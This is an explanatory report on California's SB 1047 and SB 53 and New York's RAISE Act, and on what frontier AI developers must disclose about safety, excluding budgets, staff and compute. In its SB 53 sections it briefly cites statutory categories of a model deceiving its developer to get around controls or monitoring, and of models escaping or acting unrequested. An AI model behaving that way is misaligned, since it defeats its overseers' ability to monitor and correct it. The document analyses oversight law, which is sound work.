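# What California and New York Require Frontier AI Developers to Disclose, and Why Safety Spending Is Not on the List

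## What are these laws, and what would it mean to disclose safety spending?

California's Senate Bill 53 (SB 53) and New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education Act (the RAISE Act) are state laws on frontier AI, meaning the most powerful general-purpose AI models. Both require the companies that build these models to publish how they manage the risk of catastrophe and to report serious safety incidents to the state. A catastrophe here is roughly a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does more than $1 billion of property damage. Neither law requires a company to disclose how much money, staff or computing power it puts into safety. SB 1047, a stricter California bill that came before them and never became law, would not have required this either.

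### The three texts

State Senator Scott Wiener wrote SB 1047, and the California legislature passed it in 2024. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2025), a think tank, the bill would have covered models trained with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations at a cost of over $100 million. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it that September and commissioned an expert report on what the state should do instead. The report, published in June 2025, emphasized transparency, according to CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*.

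SB 53 was Wiener's second attempt, which the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* calls a "pared-down successor". Newsom signed it on 29 September 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026. The law, formally the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, requires developers to publish their safety plans, keep to them and report what goes wrong, but largely lets them decide what the plans contain.

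New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025, before SB 53 became law. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it on 19 December 2025 after negotiating a chapter amendment, which is how New York's legislature changes a law the governor has just signed. She signed the amendment on 27 March 2026. The law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) gives this sequence and treats the amended text as the final version, effective 1 January 2027. The amendment repealed the original article and replaced it with one that follows California's wording closely. Much of the 2025 commentary on the RAISE Act therefore concerns a text that will never apply.

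As of December 2026, SB 53 is in force, and the RAISE Act has been enacted but does not yet bind developers. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes a third, similar law that Illinois has enacted.

### Who the enacted laws cover

California and New York use the same two tests, one for the model and one for the company, and word them almost identically.

The model test is based on training compute, the number of arithmetic operations a developer uses to train a model. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) defines a "frontier model" as a foundation model trained with more than 10^26 operations. A foundation model is trained on broad data, general in its output and adaptable to many kinds of task. A chip that sustained 10^15 operations a second would take about 3,200 years to reach the threshold, and ten thousand of them would take just under four months. The European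 Union's AI Act sets its threshold at 10^25, a tenth as high.

Developers must count the computing they use for the first training run and for any later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for good answers. A company becomes a "frontier developer" once it has trained a model above the computing threshold, or has begun to train one that it intends to take above it.

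A "large frontier developer" is a frontier developer that, together with its affiliates, had more than $500 million in gross revenue in the preceding calendar year. Affiliates are companies under common control, so a small laboratory inside a big corporation counts as large even if it sells nothing itself. Investment does not count as revenue, so an independent start-up that has raised billions but has little revenue is not a large frontier developer.

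Both laws require every frontier developer to publish some basic facts about each new frontier model and to report critical safety incidents. Only large developers have to publish summaries of their risk assessments and a frontier AI framework, the document that sets out how they assess and manage catastrophic risk. Each state's attorney general can seek civil penalties only against large developers. New York's version, the New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, adds a territorial limit by covering only frontier models that someone develops, deploys or operates at least partly in New York. It also exempts universities in the state when they do academic research.

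Recent evidence suggests that the compute test covers fewer models than its drafters probably expected. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026), the chief science officer of Anthropic, disclosed that most of the company's Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10^26 operations to train. According to *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, that figure includes reinforcement learning, so it appears to match how the statutes count compute. A model below the threshold is not a "frontier model" in either state, and its developer doesn't have to publish a transparency report for it. The law still covers the developer if it has trained, or started to train, at least one model above the threshold.

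California's lawmakers expected some drift of this kind, so they required the state's Department of Technology to review the definitions every year, starting by 1 January 2027, and recommend changes. Only the legislature can make those changes, by passing a new law.

### Three ways to measure safety resources

"Safety resources" means the money, staff and computing power that a developer devotes to making its models safe, as distinct from making them more capable. Each of the three gives a measure:

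- **Budget:** what the developer spends on safety over some period, including salaries, computing and outside contractors.
- **Headcount:** how many people work on safety.
- **Compute:** how much of the developer's chip time goes to safety work.

These measures overlap, since a budget includes the cost of the staff and the chips, but they can give very different impressions of the same company. For example, a hypothetical developer employs 1,000 research staff at a cost of $500,000 a year each and spends $3.5 billion a year on computing for research. The 150 staff who work on safety use 3% of that computing.

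| Measure | All research | Safety | Safety's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Headcount | 1,000 people | 150 people | 15% |
| Compute, at cost | $3.5 billion | $105 million | 3% |
| Budget (salaries plus compute) | $4.0 billion | $180 million | 4.5% |

The company can truthfully advertise that more than one in seven of its researchers works on safety, while a critic can truthfully reply that 97% of its research computing goes to something else. If the company spends another $3.5 billion on computing to serve its customers, and the critic includes that in the total, safety's share of compute drops to 1.5%. Suppose that next year the company doubles its research computing and raises safety's part of it from $105 million to $140 million, with the same staff. The safety budget would rise by about a fifth, but its share of research spending would fall below 3%.

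The example gives computing far more weight than salaries because the leading companies now spend so much on it. *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, by You, published by the research group Epoch AI, estimates that Anthropic spent almost $10 billion on computing and infrastructure from July to September 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. At that rate, one percentage point of compute spending is nearly $100 million a quarter.

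There is a reasonable case that compute is the best measure of safety spending. *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development* (Wheatley, 2026) quotes Anthropic calling compute "among the most verifiable inputs" to AI research. Chip time is a physical quantity that a company can log and an auditor can check. Headcount is harder to verify, because a manager can turn an engineer into a "safety engineer" by editing a job title.

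But a low share of computing does not necessarily mean little effort on safety. Reading a model's transcripts, designing tests and deciding which risks are unacceptable all depend more on people than on computing. Anthropic made a similar point in September 2026, when it voluntarily published an estimate that safety used about 6% of its research computing in one week of July. It cautioned that safety research usually needs less computing than frontier training, so the share does not directly show its overall safety effort. *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), from the Chinese technology outlet IT之家, reports this caveat. A company with a single-digit share has an obvious interest in making this argument, but the invented developer above shows that it can be true.

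Public commitments also use different measures. Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, cites two of the best known. In 2023 OpenAI pledged 20% of the computing power it had secured by then, over four years, to aligning superintelligent AI. In 2024 Yoshua Bengio and colleagues called for at least a third of AI research and development budgets to go to safety and ethical use. These are fractions of different things, so they can't be compared directly, and a developer's compute figure would not show whether it had met the budget target.

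All three measures share a harder problem, which is deciding what counts as safety. Research that makes a model follow instructions more reliably may make it safer, but it also makes it easier to sell. Romeo Dean and Thomas Larsen, who have designed a scheme for publishing compute figures, classify any work that improves capabilities as capabilities work, even if it also helps safety (*Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, 2026). In their sample disclosure, research with minimal effects on capabilities takes 4% of the company's computing, and automated monitors that check for misuse take another 4%. The "safety share" could therefore be 4%, 8% with the monitors included, or about 6% if the research figure is divided by research computing alone. Any law that required companies to disclose a safety share would have to specify how to calculate it.

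### Inputs, processes and results

Disclosures can cover a developer's *inputs* (what it spends), *processes* (what procedures it has) or *results* (what its tests and incidents show).

Suppose a developer wants to know whether its new model could help someone make a biological weapon. The inputs are the specialists it assigns, the weeks they get and the computing power they use. The process is the written procedure, under which testing comes before release, a stated score triggers extra safeguards, and a named executive can stop the launch. The result is how much the model helped when the specialists tried it.

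A developer could do well on one of these and badly on another. Two companies might publish identical testing procedures while one assigns forty people to the work and the other assigns two. A company might also spend heavily on research that finds nothing useful, and its inputs would then make it look better than it is. Results provide the most information about the model itself, which is a good reason for a regulator to want them first. But they depend on how hard the developer looked. A report that testers found no dangerous capability is stronger evidence after three months of work than after three days, and a reader who sees only the result cannot tell the difference. Inputs help readers judge how far to trust everything else, which is probably the best reason to want them as well.

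The two enacted laws mostly require disclosure of processes, the middle category. A frontier AI framework describes processes such as how the developer sets its danger thresholds, when it applies safeguards and how it secures its models against theft. The laws also cover results. A large frontier developer must publish summaries of its risk assessments with each new frontier model, and incident reports go to the state but are not made public. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment study of how to implement SB 53, explains the reasoning behind this design. Because companies hold most of the technical expertise, the state trusts them to devise their own risk management and disclose the evidence for it, and government bodies then check the claims.

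Neither statute requires developers to disclose the inputs to safety work, such as its budget, number of staff or computing power. New York requires one filing that California does not, a disclosure statement from each large frontier developer, which covers the company's names, addresses, owners and contacts. As of December 2026, the enacted laws therefore require developers to disclose processes and some results, but not inputs. This may soon change. Focal News' *California Bill Would Cap Computing Power for Self-Improving AI* reports that California's attorney general and a state senator introduced a bill that month to cap the share of computing power that the largest developers may devote to self-improving AI.

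## What did the drafts of SB 1047 require?

SB 1047 would have imposed heavier duties than either of the laws that came after it, but it did not require developers to report their safety spending. LegiScan's *Bill Texts* (2024) lists twelve versions, from the draft that Senator Wiener introduced on 7 February 2024 to the enrolled bill, the final text that the legislature sent to the governor in September. None of the main versions (the February draft, the June and July rewrites, the late August text and the enrolled bill) required a developer to report its safety budget, the number of its safety staff or the share of its computing power that went to safety. The February draft came closest, because it let a new state office decide what else developers had to report.

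### The February draft

Under the first version, the California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Systems Act* (2024), a developer's obligations depended on whether it could make a "positive safety determination", which it had to decide before it started training. This meant reasonably excluding the possibility that the model would have a hazardous capability or come close to having one. A hazardous capability was, roughly, the ability to make it much easier to cause mass casualties with an unconventional weapon, or $500 million of damage through a cyberattack or through the model's own criminal conduct.

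Since the new model did not exist yet, it could qualify if the developer concluded that it would score lower on every relevant benchmark than an existing model that plainly lacked hazardous capabilities. The developer then had to certify the basis for its conclusion under penalty of perjury, which made a deliberately false certificate a crime.

A developer that could not make the determination could still train the model unless an unreasonable risk of critical harm remained. It then took on the bill's full set of duties. It had to secure the model against theft, be able to shut it down, write a safety and security protocol, put senior staff in charge of carrying out the protocol, and file a compliance certification every year. It could make the determination after training if tests on the finished model were reassuring.

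Developers would have submitted the certifications to the Frontier Model Division, a new office in California's Department of Technology. The Division would have reviewed them, published a summary of its findings, written safety standards and charged developers fees to cover its costs. In each annual certification, developers would have had to describe the model's hazardous capabilities and the risk that the protocol would fail to contain them, and supply any "other information" the Division considered useful for the certification.

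The Division could plausibly have used this clause to request the number of people who tested a model, or the computing power they used. A developer might have objected that the certification covered only compliance with the bill, which set no minimum for either. The clause was removed before the end of the summer, so nobody had to settle the question.

### The June and July rewrites

By June the bill called the safety determination a "limited duty exemption". The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection proposed abolishing the exemption in *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024), its analysis for a hearing on 18 June. The committee argued that the whole bill rested on the idea that models above a certain size are inherently risky, so it made little sense to exempt some of them completely. The analysis also quotes the California Chamber of Commerce, which complained of a "perpetual catch-22"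 because a developer had to train a model to test it, but could not train it without first making the determination. The Chamber overstated the problem, since a developer could skip the exemption and train under the full duties.

The same rewrite deleted the "other information" clause and instead required the officer who signed the certification to describe how he or she had checked compliance, including the materials reviewed and any outside parties relied on. The committee's analysis explains many of its changes at length but doesn't discuss this one, so there is no sign that anyone was thinking about safety resources when the clause was deleted.

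The committee also made outside audits compulsory. The February draft let developers use third-party auditors "as appropriate". The June rewrite required a certificate from a state-accredited auditor, starting in 2028. The 3 July version replaced the certificate with a yearly audit and a written report assessing the developer's "internal controls".

### What the August amendments removed

Wiener made his largest set of concessions on 15 August, after discussions with industry, academics and open-source developers. Calvin's *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview* describes each one. Calvin worked for the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, one of the bill's three sponsoring groups, so his account is sympathetic to the bill, but the main changes he describes appear in the later bill text.

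| Removed in August | What took its place |
|---|---|
| The Frontier Model Division | The existing Government Operations Agency would update the compute threshold, issue safety guidance and regulate auditors |
| Certification under penalty of perjury | A signed statement of compliance, sent to the attorney general |
| Civil penalties for violations that caused no harm or imminent threat | Penalties only for violations that did |
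| Shutdown and deletion of a model as named court remedies | Ordinary injunctions |
| "Reasonable assurance" against unreasonable risk | "Reasonable care", the usual standard in injury law |
| A duty to specify exact tests before training | A testing procedure before training, and records of the actual tests before release |
| Uniform public prices for access to models and computing clusters | Nothing |
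| Developer duties for anyone who spent less than $10 million fine-tuning another company's model | Nothing |
| Separate whistleblowing channels at contractors | Access to the developer's own channel |

Some of the August changes strengthened the bill. Developers now had to publish redacted copies of their protocols and audit reports, which the bill had previously required them to send to the Division. The rules for auditors became binding. The first audits moved up from 2028 to 2026, a change that Calvin's overview does not mention. But the Division would no longer publish anonymized incident reports or a yearly summary of what developers had certified.

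None of the removed provisions concerned safety resources. The legislature revised the text again on 22 August. The Assembly passed that version almost unchanged on 28 August, and the Senate passed it the next day.

### The $100 million test

The final version of the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) covered a new model only if its training took more than 10^26 operations and that much computing cost more than $100 million at average cloud prices when training began. The February draft had no cost threshold, but the bill had one by June. A separate rule covered fine-tuned versions of these models, with thresholds of 3 × 10^25 operations and $10 million.

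The two tests coincide when computing costs $1 per 10^18 operations, because a training run of 10^26 operations then costs $100 million. Suppose a rented chip does 10^18 useful operations an hour and costs $2 an hour. The run takes 100 million chip-hours and costs $200 million, so the bill covers the model. If the rental price falls to 50 cents an hour, the same run costs $50 million and the bill doesn't cover the model. The developer would have to use twice as much computing to reach the $100 million threshold.

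Falling prices would therefore have shrunk the bill's reach. State officials could have changed the compute threshold from 2027, but only the legislature could have changed the dollar figure, apart from a yearly adjustment for inflation. The Assembly committee recognized this and accepted that lawmakers might have to revisit the issue.

The developer would have made this calculation itself, and the bill did not require it to report the result. The calculation covered only the computing for the training run, and the bill did not require a separate one for safety spending. A company that spent $50 million on safety research would have arrived at the same figure as one that spent nothing, if both trained the same model.

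The penalties also depended on spending. A court could fine a developer up to 10% of the cost of the training compute for a first violation and 30% for a later one, or up to $10 million and $30 million for a model whose training compute cost $100 million. The February draft had based its fines on the cost of developing the model, "excluding labor cost". Wiener and his colleagues were willing to write a developer's spending into law, but they used it to decide whom to regulate and how much to fine them.

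### What the final bill required of developers

The bill required a developer to write a safety and security protocol before training a covered model. The protocol had to explain how the developer would take reasonable care to avoid an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The bill defined critical harm as mass casualties, damage of $500 million or more from certain causes, or other harms of similar gravity. The protocol also had to include a testing procedure and the conditions for a shutdown, in enough detail for an outsider to check whether the developer had followed it. The developer had to publish the protocol but could redact trade secrets, confidential information and anything that might endanger public safety. The attorney general could see the unredacted version on request.

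The developer also had to be able to shut down the training run, the model and any copies it controlled. Open-source developers had worried about having to build a kill switch into models that anyone could download. Limiting the requirement to copies under the developer's control largely addressed this concern.

The developer had to designate "senior personnel" to be responsible for making sure that employees and contractors followed its protocol. The bill set no requirements for their number, hours or staff, so one vice president with many other duties might have been enough.

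Before release, the developer had to assess whether the model could cause critical harm and keep test records detailed enough for others to repeat the tests. It could not release the model if an unreasonable risk remained. Within 30 days of release, and every year after, it had to send the attorney general a statement of compliance signed by its chief technology officer or someone more senior. The statement had to cover the harms the model might cause, the risk that the protocol was insufficient, and how the officer had verified compliance.

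Developers would have had 72 hours to report a safety incident to the attorney general. Incidents included the theft or escape of a model's weights (the numbers, set during training, that determine how the model behaves), a failure of important controls, and a model acting in ways that no user had requested. Each counted only if it demonstrably increased the risk of critical harm.

### Could an auditor have looked at staffing?

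From 2026, each developer would have had to hire an independent auditor every year. The auditor's report would have had to assess the developer's internal controls in detail, including the "designation and empowerment of senior personnel" who oversaw compliance. The bill does not define internal controls, but in ordinary auditing the term means the checks a company uses to make sure people follow its rules. Here it would probably have covered matters such as who could approve a release, who had access to the model's weights and what happened when a test went badly.

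The word "empowerment" might have led auditors to consider staffing. A senior official with no staff and no authority to delay a launch is not meaningfully empowered, so a careful auditor could have asked how many people reported to that official and whether they could keep up with the work. If the protocol itself had promised, say, a ten-person testing team for every new model, the auditor would have had to check that the team existed.

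The audit clause would still have fallen well short of requiring developers to disclose their safety resources. The auditor would have checked compliance with the bill, which set no minimum level of staffing, so a tiny team that followed a modest protocol could have passed. The clause was also concerned with the people who enforced the rules, which gave an auditor little reason to count the researchers who study how to make models safer, who may be most of a company's safety staff. A developer might also have redacted any staffing figures as trade secrets before publishing the report, although the attorney general could have demanded the full copy.

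The bill required the Government Operations Agency to issue binding rules for these audits by January 2027. The rules had to protect the integrity, independence, efficiency and effectiveness of auditing. Under that wording, the agency could perhaps have told auditors to examine staffing, though nothing in it suggested doing so.

Safety resources might also have come up in court. In deciding whether a developer had taken reasonable care, a court could consider how rigorously the developer had investigated the risks and how its protocol compared with those of similar companies. The state's lawyers would have had good reason to find out how many people did the testing and for how long. But they could have done so only after the state sued, and the evidence would have covered a single company.

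### Records from computing clusters

SB 1047 also placed duties on companies that rent out computing clusters with a theoretical capacity of at least 10^20 operations a second. A cluster of that size running at full capacity would perform 10^26 operations in under twelve days. When a customer used enough computing to train a covered model, the operator had to record the customer's identity, contact details, business purpose and means of payment, log the IP addresses, dates and times of access, and assess whether the customer intended to train such a model. The operator had to keep appropriate records for seven years and show them to the attorney general on request. It also had to be able to shut down the customer's models.

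These records would have helped the state find out who was training large models, but they would not have shown how a customer divided its computing between safety and other work, because the operator only had to ask for a general business purpose. The duty also applied only when "a customer" used the cluster, so a developer that trained models in its own data centers would probably not have generated any records.

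### The veto and the reply

Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024, objecting mainly to how it selected models. Newsom (2024), in *SB 1047 Veto Message*, argued that a law limited to the largest and most expensive models could give the public "a false sense of security", since smaller, specialized models might be just as dangerous. He also objected that the bill applied strict standards to a large model's most basic functions without considering whether a system worked in a high-risk setting, made critical decisions or handled sensitive data. He wrote that any such law should rest on "empirical evidence and science".

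Newsom's first objection has some force because most of Anthropic's 2026 models fell below the compute threshold, although these are general-purpose models, not the specialized ones he had in mind. But a year after the veto he signed SB 53, which uses the same threshold, so he evidently did not consider the threshold a fatal flaw in every law. He also did not oppose regulation in general, and wrote that he agreed with Wiener that the state could not wait for a catastrophe, and that developers must adopt safety protocols.

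In *Senator Wiener Responds to Governor Newsom Vetoing Landmark AI Bill*, published by his office, Senator Scott Wiener called the veto a setback for the oversight of powerful companies, whose voluntary commitments "are not enforceable and rarely work out well for the public". He said the governor had faulted the bill both for going too far and for not going far enough, and he called any suggestion that it lacked an empirical basis "patently absurd". He also complained that Newsom's office had not raised these criticisms while there was still time to change the bill.

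Neither man mentioned what developers spend on safety. The background notes to Wiener's press release come closest, citing a survey in which 70% of AI researchers said their field should give safety a higher priority.

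## What must developers publish and report under California's SB 53?

SB 53 kept a central requirement of SB 1047, that developers write, publish and follow a safety plan. It dropped the ban on releasing a model that poses an unreasonable risk, the requirement to be able to shut a model down, and the yearly audit. Section 22757.12 of California's Business and Professions Code lists what developers must publish, section 22757.13 covers incident reports, and section 22757.15 sets the penalties. Sections 1107 to 1107.2 of the Labor Code protect whistleblowers.

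None of these sections requires a developer to disclose its safety resources, but several affect what it can say if it chooses to discuss those resources.

### The frontier AI framework

Section 22757.12(a) requires a large frontier developer to write, implement and comply with a frontier AI framework, and to publish it on its website. The framework must describe how the developer "approaches" ten subjects, a verb that gives developers a lot of room. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), an analysis for a hearing on 11 September, described the bill as setting no particular standards and simply requiring developers to explain "whether and how" they assess and manage catastrophic risks. On that reading, a developer could probably satisfy some of the items by explaining that it does very little.

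These are the ten subjects, in the order the California Legislature listed them:

1. Standards. The developer must describe how it incorporates national standards, international standards and "industry-consensus best practices". The act doesn't name any, so the developer chooses which ones to discuss.
2. Risk thresholds. The developer must describe how it defines and assesses the thresholds it uses to judge whether a model's capabilities could pose a catastrophic risk. It sets these itself. One company might draw the line at any measurable help to a novice who wants to make a pathogen, and another at a model that could guide the novice through the whole process.
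3. Mitigations. The developer must describe how it applies safeguards in response to what its assessments find. The act doesn't list any safeguards or say how well they have to work.
4. Review before deployment. The developer must describe how it reviews its assessments, and the adequacy of its safeguards, when it decides whether to release a model or use it "extensively" inside the company. It decides what is adequate, and the act doesn't define "extensively". A developer may release a model that fails the review unless its own framework rules that out.
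5. Third-party assessment. The developer must describe how it uses outsiders to assess risks and to check that its safeguards work. It picks the outsiders and decides how much access they get, and the act doesn't oblige it to hire anyone.
6. Updating. The developer must describe how it revisits the framework, what triggers an update, and how it decides that a model has changed enough to need a new transparency report. This last choice gives it some control over how often it has to publish one.
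7. Security of model weights. The developer must describe the cybersecurity practices that stop outsiders or its own staff from altering or taking unreleased weights. There is no minimum level of security, and weights that the company has already released to the public are outside this item.
8. Incident response. The developer must describe how it identifies critical safety incidents and responds to them. It has less freedom here, because the act itself defines what counts as an incident.
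9. Internal governance. The developer must describe how it approaches "instituting internal governance practices to ensure implementation of these processes".
10. Internal use. The developer must describe how it assesses and manages catastrophic risk from using its models inside the company, including the risk that a model gets around the developer's oversight. It chooses the method and how often to apply it.

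The ninth item, on governance practices, comes closest to covering organization and staffing. A developer might respond by naming the executive in charge of the framework, describing a safety committee, or explaining who can stop a release. It could also say how many people do the work and whether they have enough time, but it can describe its governance practices without including either.

In the act's opening findings, the legislature declares that "mandatory, standardized, and objective reporting" is necessary. The framework is mandatory but not very standardized, because each company picks its own thresholds and methods. Readers can therefore compare a company's conduct with its own framework much more easily than they can compare two companies.

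A developer must review its framework at least once a year. If it makes a material change, it must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. The state has no power to reject the change, so a company that finds one of its commitments too expensive can weaken it as long as it publicly gives a reason by the deadline.

### What developers publish with each new model

Subdivision (c) requires a developer to publish a transparency report whenever it deploys a new frontier model or a substantially modified version of an existing one. Deploying a model means making it available to a third party, unless the main purpose is for that party to develop or evaluate it. A developer therefore doesn't have to publish this report for a model that only its own staff use.

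| Every frontier developer must give | Large frontier developers must also summarize |
|---|---|
| Its website address and a way for people to contact it | Its assessments of catastrophic risk from the model |
| The model's release date | The results of those assessments |
| The languages and kinds of output the model supports | The extent to which third-party evaluators were involved |
| The model's intended uses and any general restrictions on use | Other steps it took to fulfil its framework |

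The left-hand column covers basic product information, and most companies would publish nearly all of it anyway. The right-hand column is more useful, but the act requires only summaries of that information. A developer can put everything in a system card, the technical document that companies already tend to publish with a new model. The act encourages, but does not require, developers to match or exceed the industry's best practices in these reports.

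The third item on the right could reveal something about effort. A developer might report that twelve outside specialists tested the model for six weeks, or only that outside specialists took part. An earlier, more demanding version of the bill appears in the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025) for a hearing on 16 July. It would have required a developer to disclose the time and extent of the access it gave outside assessors before release, whether they were independent, and any limits it put on their work or on what they could tell the public.

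The length of that access measures the resources behind a test, so the July bill contained one small disclosure of inputs. It covered only outsiders, so it would not have shown how many of the developer's own staff worked on the tests or how long they had.

### Risks from models that stay inside the company

Some models may be dangerous before anyone outside the company can use them. Subdivision (d) therefore requires large frontier developers to send the Governor's Office of Emergency Services (OES), the state's disaster-response agency, a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models. The summaries are due every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that the developer sets and sends to OES in writing.

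The word "any" means that a developer cannot report only its most flattering assessments, but the act sets no minimum number of them. How much OES learns will depend on how often the developer has committed, in its own framework, to assess its internal models.

These internal-use summaries are exempt from California's Public Records Act, so the public cannot get them through a records request. OES must limit access to staff with a specific need to know. SB 53 lets OES and the attorney general send incident reports and whistleblower reports to the legislature, the governor, other state agencies and the federal government, but it gives no similar permission for the summaries.

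The California Chamber of Commerce and two technology trade associations still objected. In a joint letter quoted by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, they called the three-month schedule unnecessary and warned that criminals or foreign adversaries might get hold of the material. By then lawmakers had already made a large concession by dropping the July bill's requirement that developers publish the assessments on their websites.

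### Incident reports

Every frontier developer, large or small, must report a critical safety incident to OES within 15 days of discovering it. Section 22757.11 defines four kinds:

- Someone gains unauthorized access to a frontier model's weights, alters them or takes them, and this results in death or bodily injury.
- A catastrophic risk materializes and causes harm.
- The developer loses control of a frontier model, and this causes death or bodily injury.
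- A model deceives its developer to get around the developer's controls or monitoring, in a way that demonstrates a materially higher catastrophic risk. Deception during a test designed to provoke it doesn't count.

Only the fourth kind can occur without anyone being harmed. If a foreign intelligence service copied a leading model's weights but had not yet used them, the developer would not have to tell OES. The July text would have required developers to report such a theft. It would also have required a report when a model first crossed a danger threshold that the developer had set, which would have warned the state before any harm occurred.

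If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, the developer must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. It must still send OES the ordinary report within 15 days, according to the committee's September analysis.

The statute requires the report to give the date of the event, the reasons it qualifies, a "short and plain statement" of what happened, and whether internal use of a model was involved. The developer does not have to explain how it discovered the event or how many people were monitoring the model at the time. The act allows a company to file an amended report later, which addresses the trade associations' complaint that it may not have all the facts after 15 days.

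Members of the public can report incidents too. OES must review reports from developers and may review those from the public. From January 2027, it must give the legislature and the governor a yearly report with anonymized, aggregated information about the incidents. OES may let developers comply with a federal reporting rule instead if that rule is at least as strict as California's. A developer that chooses this option and then breaks the federal rule also violates the state act.

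Under an earlier version of the bill, which had the attorney general read these reports, the state's Department of Justice expected to need eight positions and about $2 million a year to handle them and enforce the law, according to the California Legislature's *SB 53* (2025), an analysis for the Assembly's floor debate.

### False statements and broken commitments

Subdivision (e) of section 22757.12 bans frontier developers of any size from making materially false or misleading claims about the catastrophic risks their models pose or how they manage those risks. Large developers also may not make such claims about whether they are following their frameworks. Neither ban applies to a statement that was made in good faith and was reasonable in the circumstances.

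This rule could cover voluntary claims about safety resources. Suppose a large developer announces that 200 people work full-time on preventing its models from causing a catastrophe, and the real number is 20. The attorney general could argue that the company had misled the public about its management of catastrophic risk. The company might have a defense if the dispute was about who counts as a safety worker, since reasonable people can disagree about that. A vaguer claim about spending more than anyone else on "AI safety" would be harder to challenge, because much of what companies call safety has nothing to do with catastrophes.

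A large developer also breaks the law if it fails to comply with its own framework, even if the commitment it broke goes beyond what the act requires. For example, a company that promised to put ten people on testing each new model would be in violation if it assigned six.

This constrains developers, but it may also discourage them from being specific. A commitment to have "qualified staff" review each model is much easier to keep than a commitment to have ten people review it for four weeks. The July bill would have required an auditor to identify any passage too unclear to show whether the developer had complied. The enacted law has no such requirement, though the attorney general could still sue over a framework so vague that it doesn't describe the developer's approach at all.

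### Redactions and records

Developers may redact the documents they publish under section 22757.12 when necessary to protect trade secrets, their own cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with another law. They must describe the character of each redaction and justify it as far as the reasons for the redaction allow, and must keep the redacted information for five years.

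The trade associations wanted to go further and remove any duty to disclose confidential information. They argued that this would work better than making companies justify each redaction. It would also have made omissions harder to detect, because companies could have left information out without a visible redaction.

The five-year rule is the act's only record-keeping requirement. Unlike SB 1047, SB 53 does not entitle the attorney general to the unredacted text on request, so the state would presumably have to get it through an investigation or a lawsuit.

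A developer that included staffing or budget figures in its framework could try to redact them as trade secrets, but it would have little reason to, because it can leave them out.

### Whistleblowers

The Labor Code sections protect a "covered employee", meaning an employee who is responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. A frontier developer may not retaliate against such a person, or use a contract or policy to silence them, for reporting either of two things:

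- The developer's activities pose a "specific and substantial danger" to public health or safety because of a catastrophic risk.
- The developer has violated the transparency rules described above.

The employee must have reasonable cause to believe this and must report it to the attorney general, a federal authority, a manager or a colleague with the authority to investigate. The new sections do not protect someone who goes to a newspaper. Other employees must rely on the state's general whistleblower law, which already protects people who report violations of law to the authorities.

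Large developers must also provide a channel for anonymous reports. They must give monthly updates to the person who made a report and share reports with their officers and directors every quarter, excluding any officer or director whom the report accuses. An employee who sues over retaliation only has to show that the protected report probably contributed to it. The developer must then prove, by the higher standard of "clear and convincing evidence", that it would have acted the same way without the report.

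The act sets no minimum size for a safety team, so understaffing is not a violation unless the framework promised more people. Otherwise, an employee who thought the team was too small would have to argue that the shortage created a specific and substantial danger. This might work for someone who could point to a dangerous model that nobody had time to test, but probably not for someone with a general complaint about priorities.

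The July bill protected a wider group, including ordinary employees, contractors, freelancers, unpaid advisers and board members. The committee's September analysis noted that outside auditors and red-teamers, specialists who attack a model to find its weaknesses, had lost this protection. This was a significant loss because they may know a lot about how thoroughly a company tests its models.

### Penalties

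Under section 22757.15, a large frontier developer faces a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation, depending on severity. The penalty applies if the developer fails to publish or send a required document, makes a prohibited statement, fails to report an incident or doesn't follow its own framework. Only the attorney general can sue to recover the penalty. Smaller frontier developers are exempt from these penalties, although their employees can sue over retaliation.

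The maximum fine of $1 million per violation is less than 0.2% of annual revenue for any company the state can fine, because the law's penalties apply only to companies with revenue above $500 million. Based on Epoch AI's estimate of Anthropic's spending rate in the third quarter of 2026, $1 million covers less than 15 minutes of the company's computing and infrastructure. The total could be larger if a court counted many violations, but the act doesn't specify whether a report that is 30 days late is one violation or 30.

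The committee described the final penalties as much more lenient than SB 1047's, and listed the fall in the maximum from $10 million to $1 million among the concessions to opponents. But the July bill had tiers:

| Type of violation | July maximum | Enacted maximum |
|---|---|---|
| Unknowing, with no material risk of death, serious injury or catastrophe | $10,000, with 30 days to fix a first violation | $1 million |
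| Knowing with no such risk, or unknowing with such a risk | $100,000 | $1 million |
| Knowing, with such a risk, first time | $1 million | $1 million |
| Knowing, with such a risk, repeated | $10 million | $1 million |

The maximum fine fell only for repeated violations of the most serious kind. It rose a hundredfold for minor violations, which also lost their grace period. The trade associations complained about a $1 million fine for "a possible paperwork error". A court would probably impose far less for a late document, since the amount has to reflect the severity of the violation.

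### How the bill changed during 2025

Wiener introduced SB 53 on 7 January 2025, according to AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an entry in an online archive of AI laws. The digests in Digital Democracy's *SB 53* (2025) show that early versions of the bill dealt with whistleblowers and with CalCompute, a proposed public computing cluster for researchers and start-ups. CalCompute is still in the enacted law, but its provisions take effect only if the legislature funds them. A consortium would then have to analyze what the cluster would cost the state and examine the state's technology workforce. SB 53 calls for no other analysis of computing costs or staff.

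Wiener added the publication requirements in July, a few weeks after Newsom's expert group released its final report, according to *California's New AI Safety Bill Rises from the Ashes of SB 1047*, an article by MultiState, a firm that tracks state legislation.

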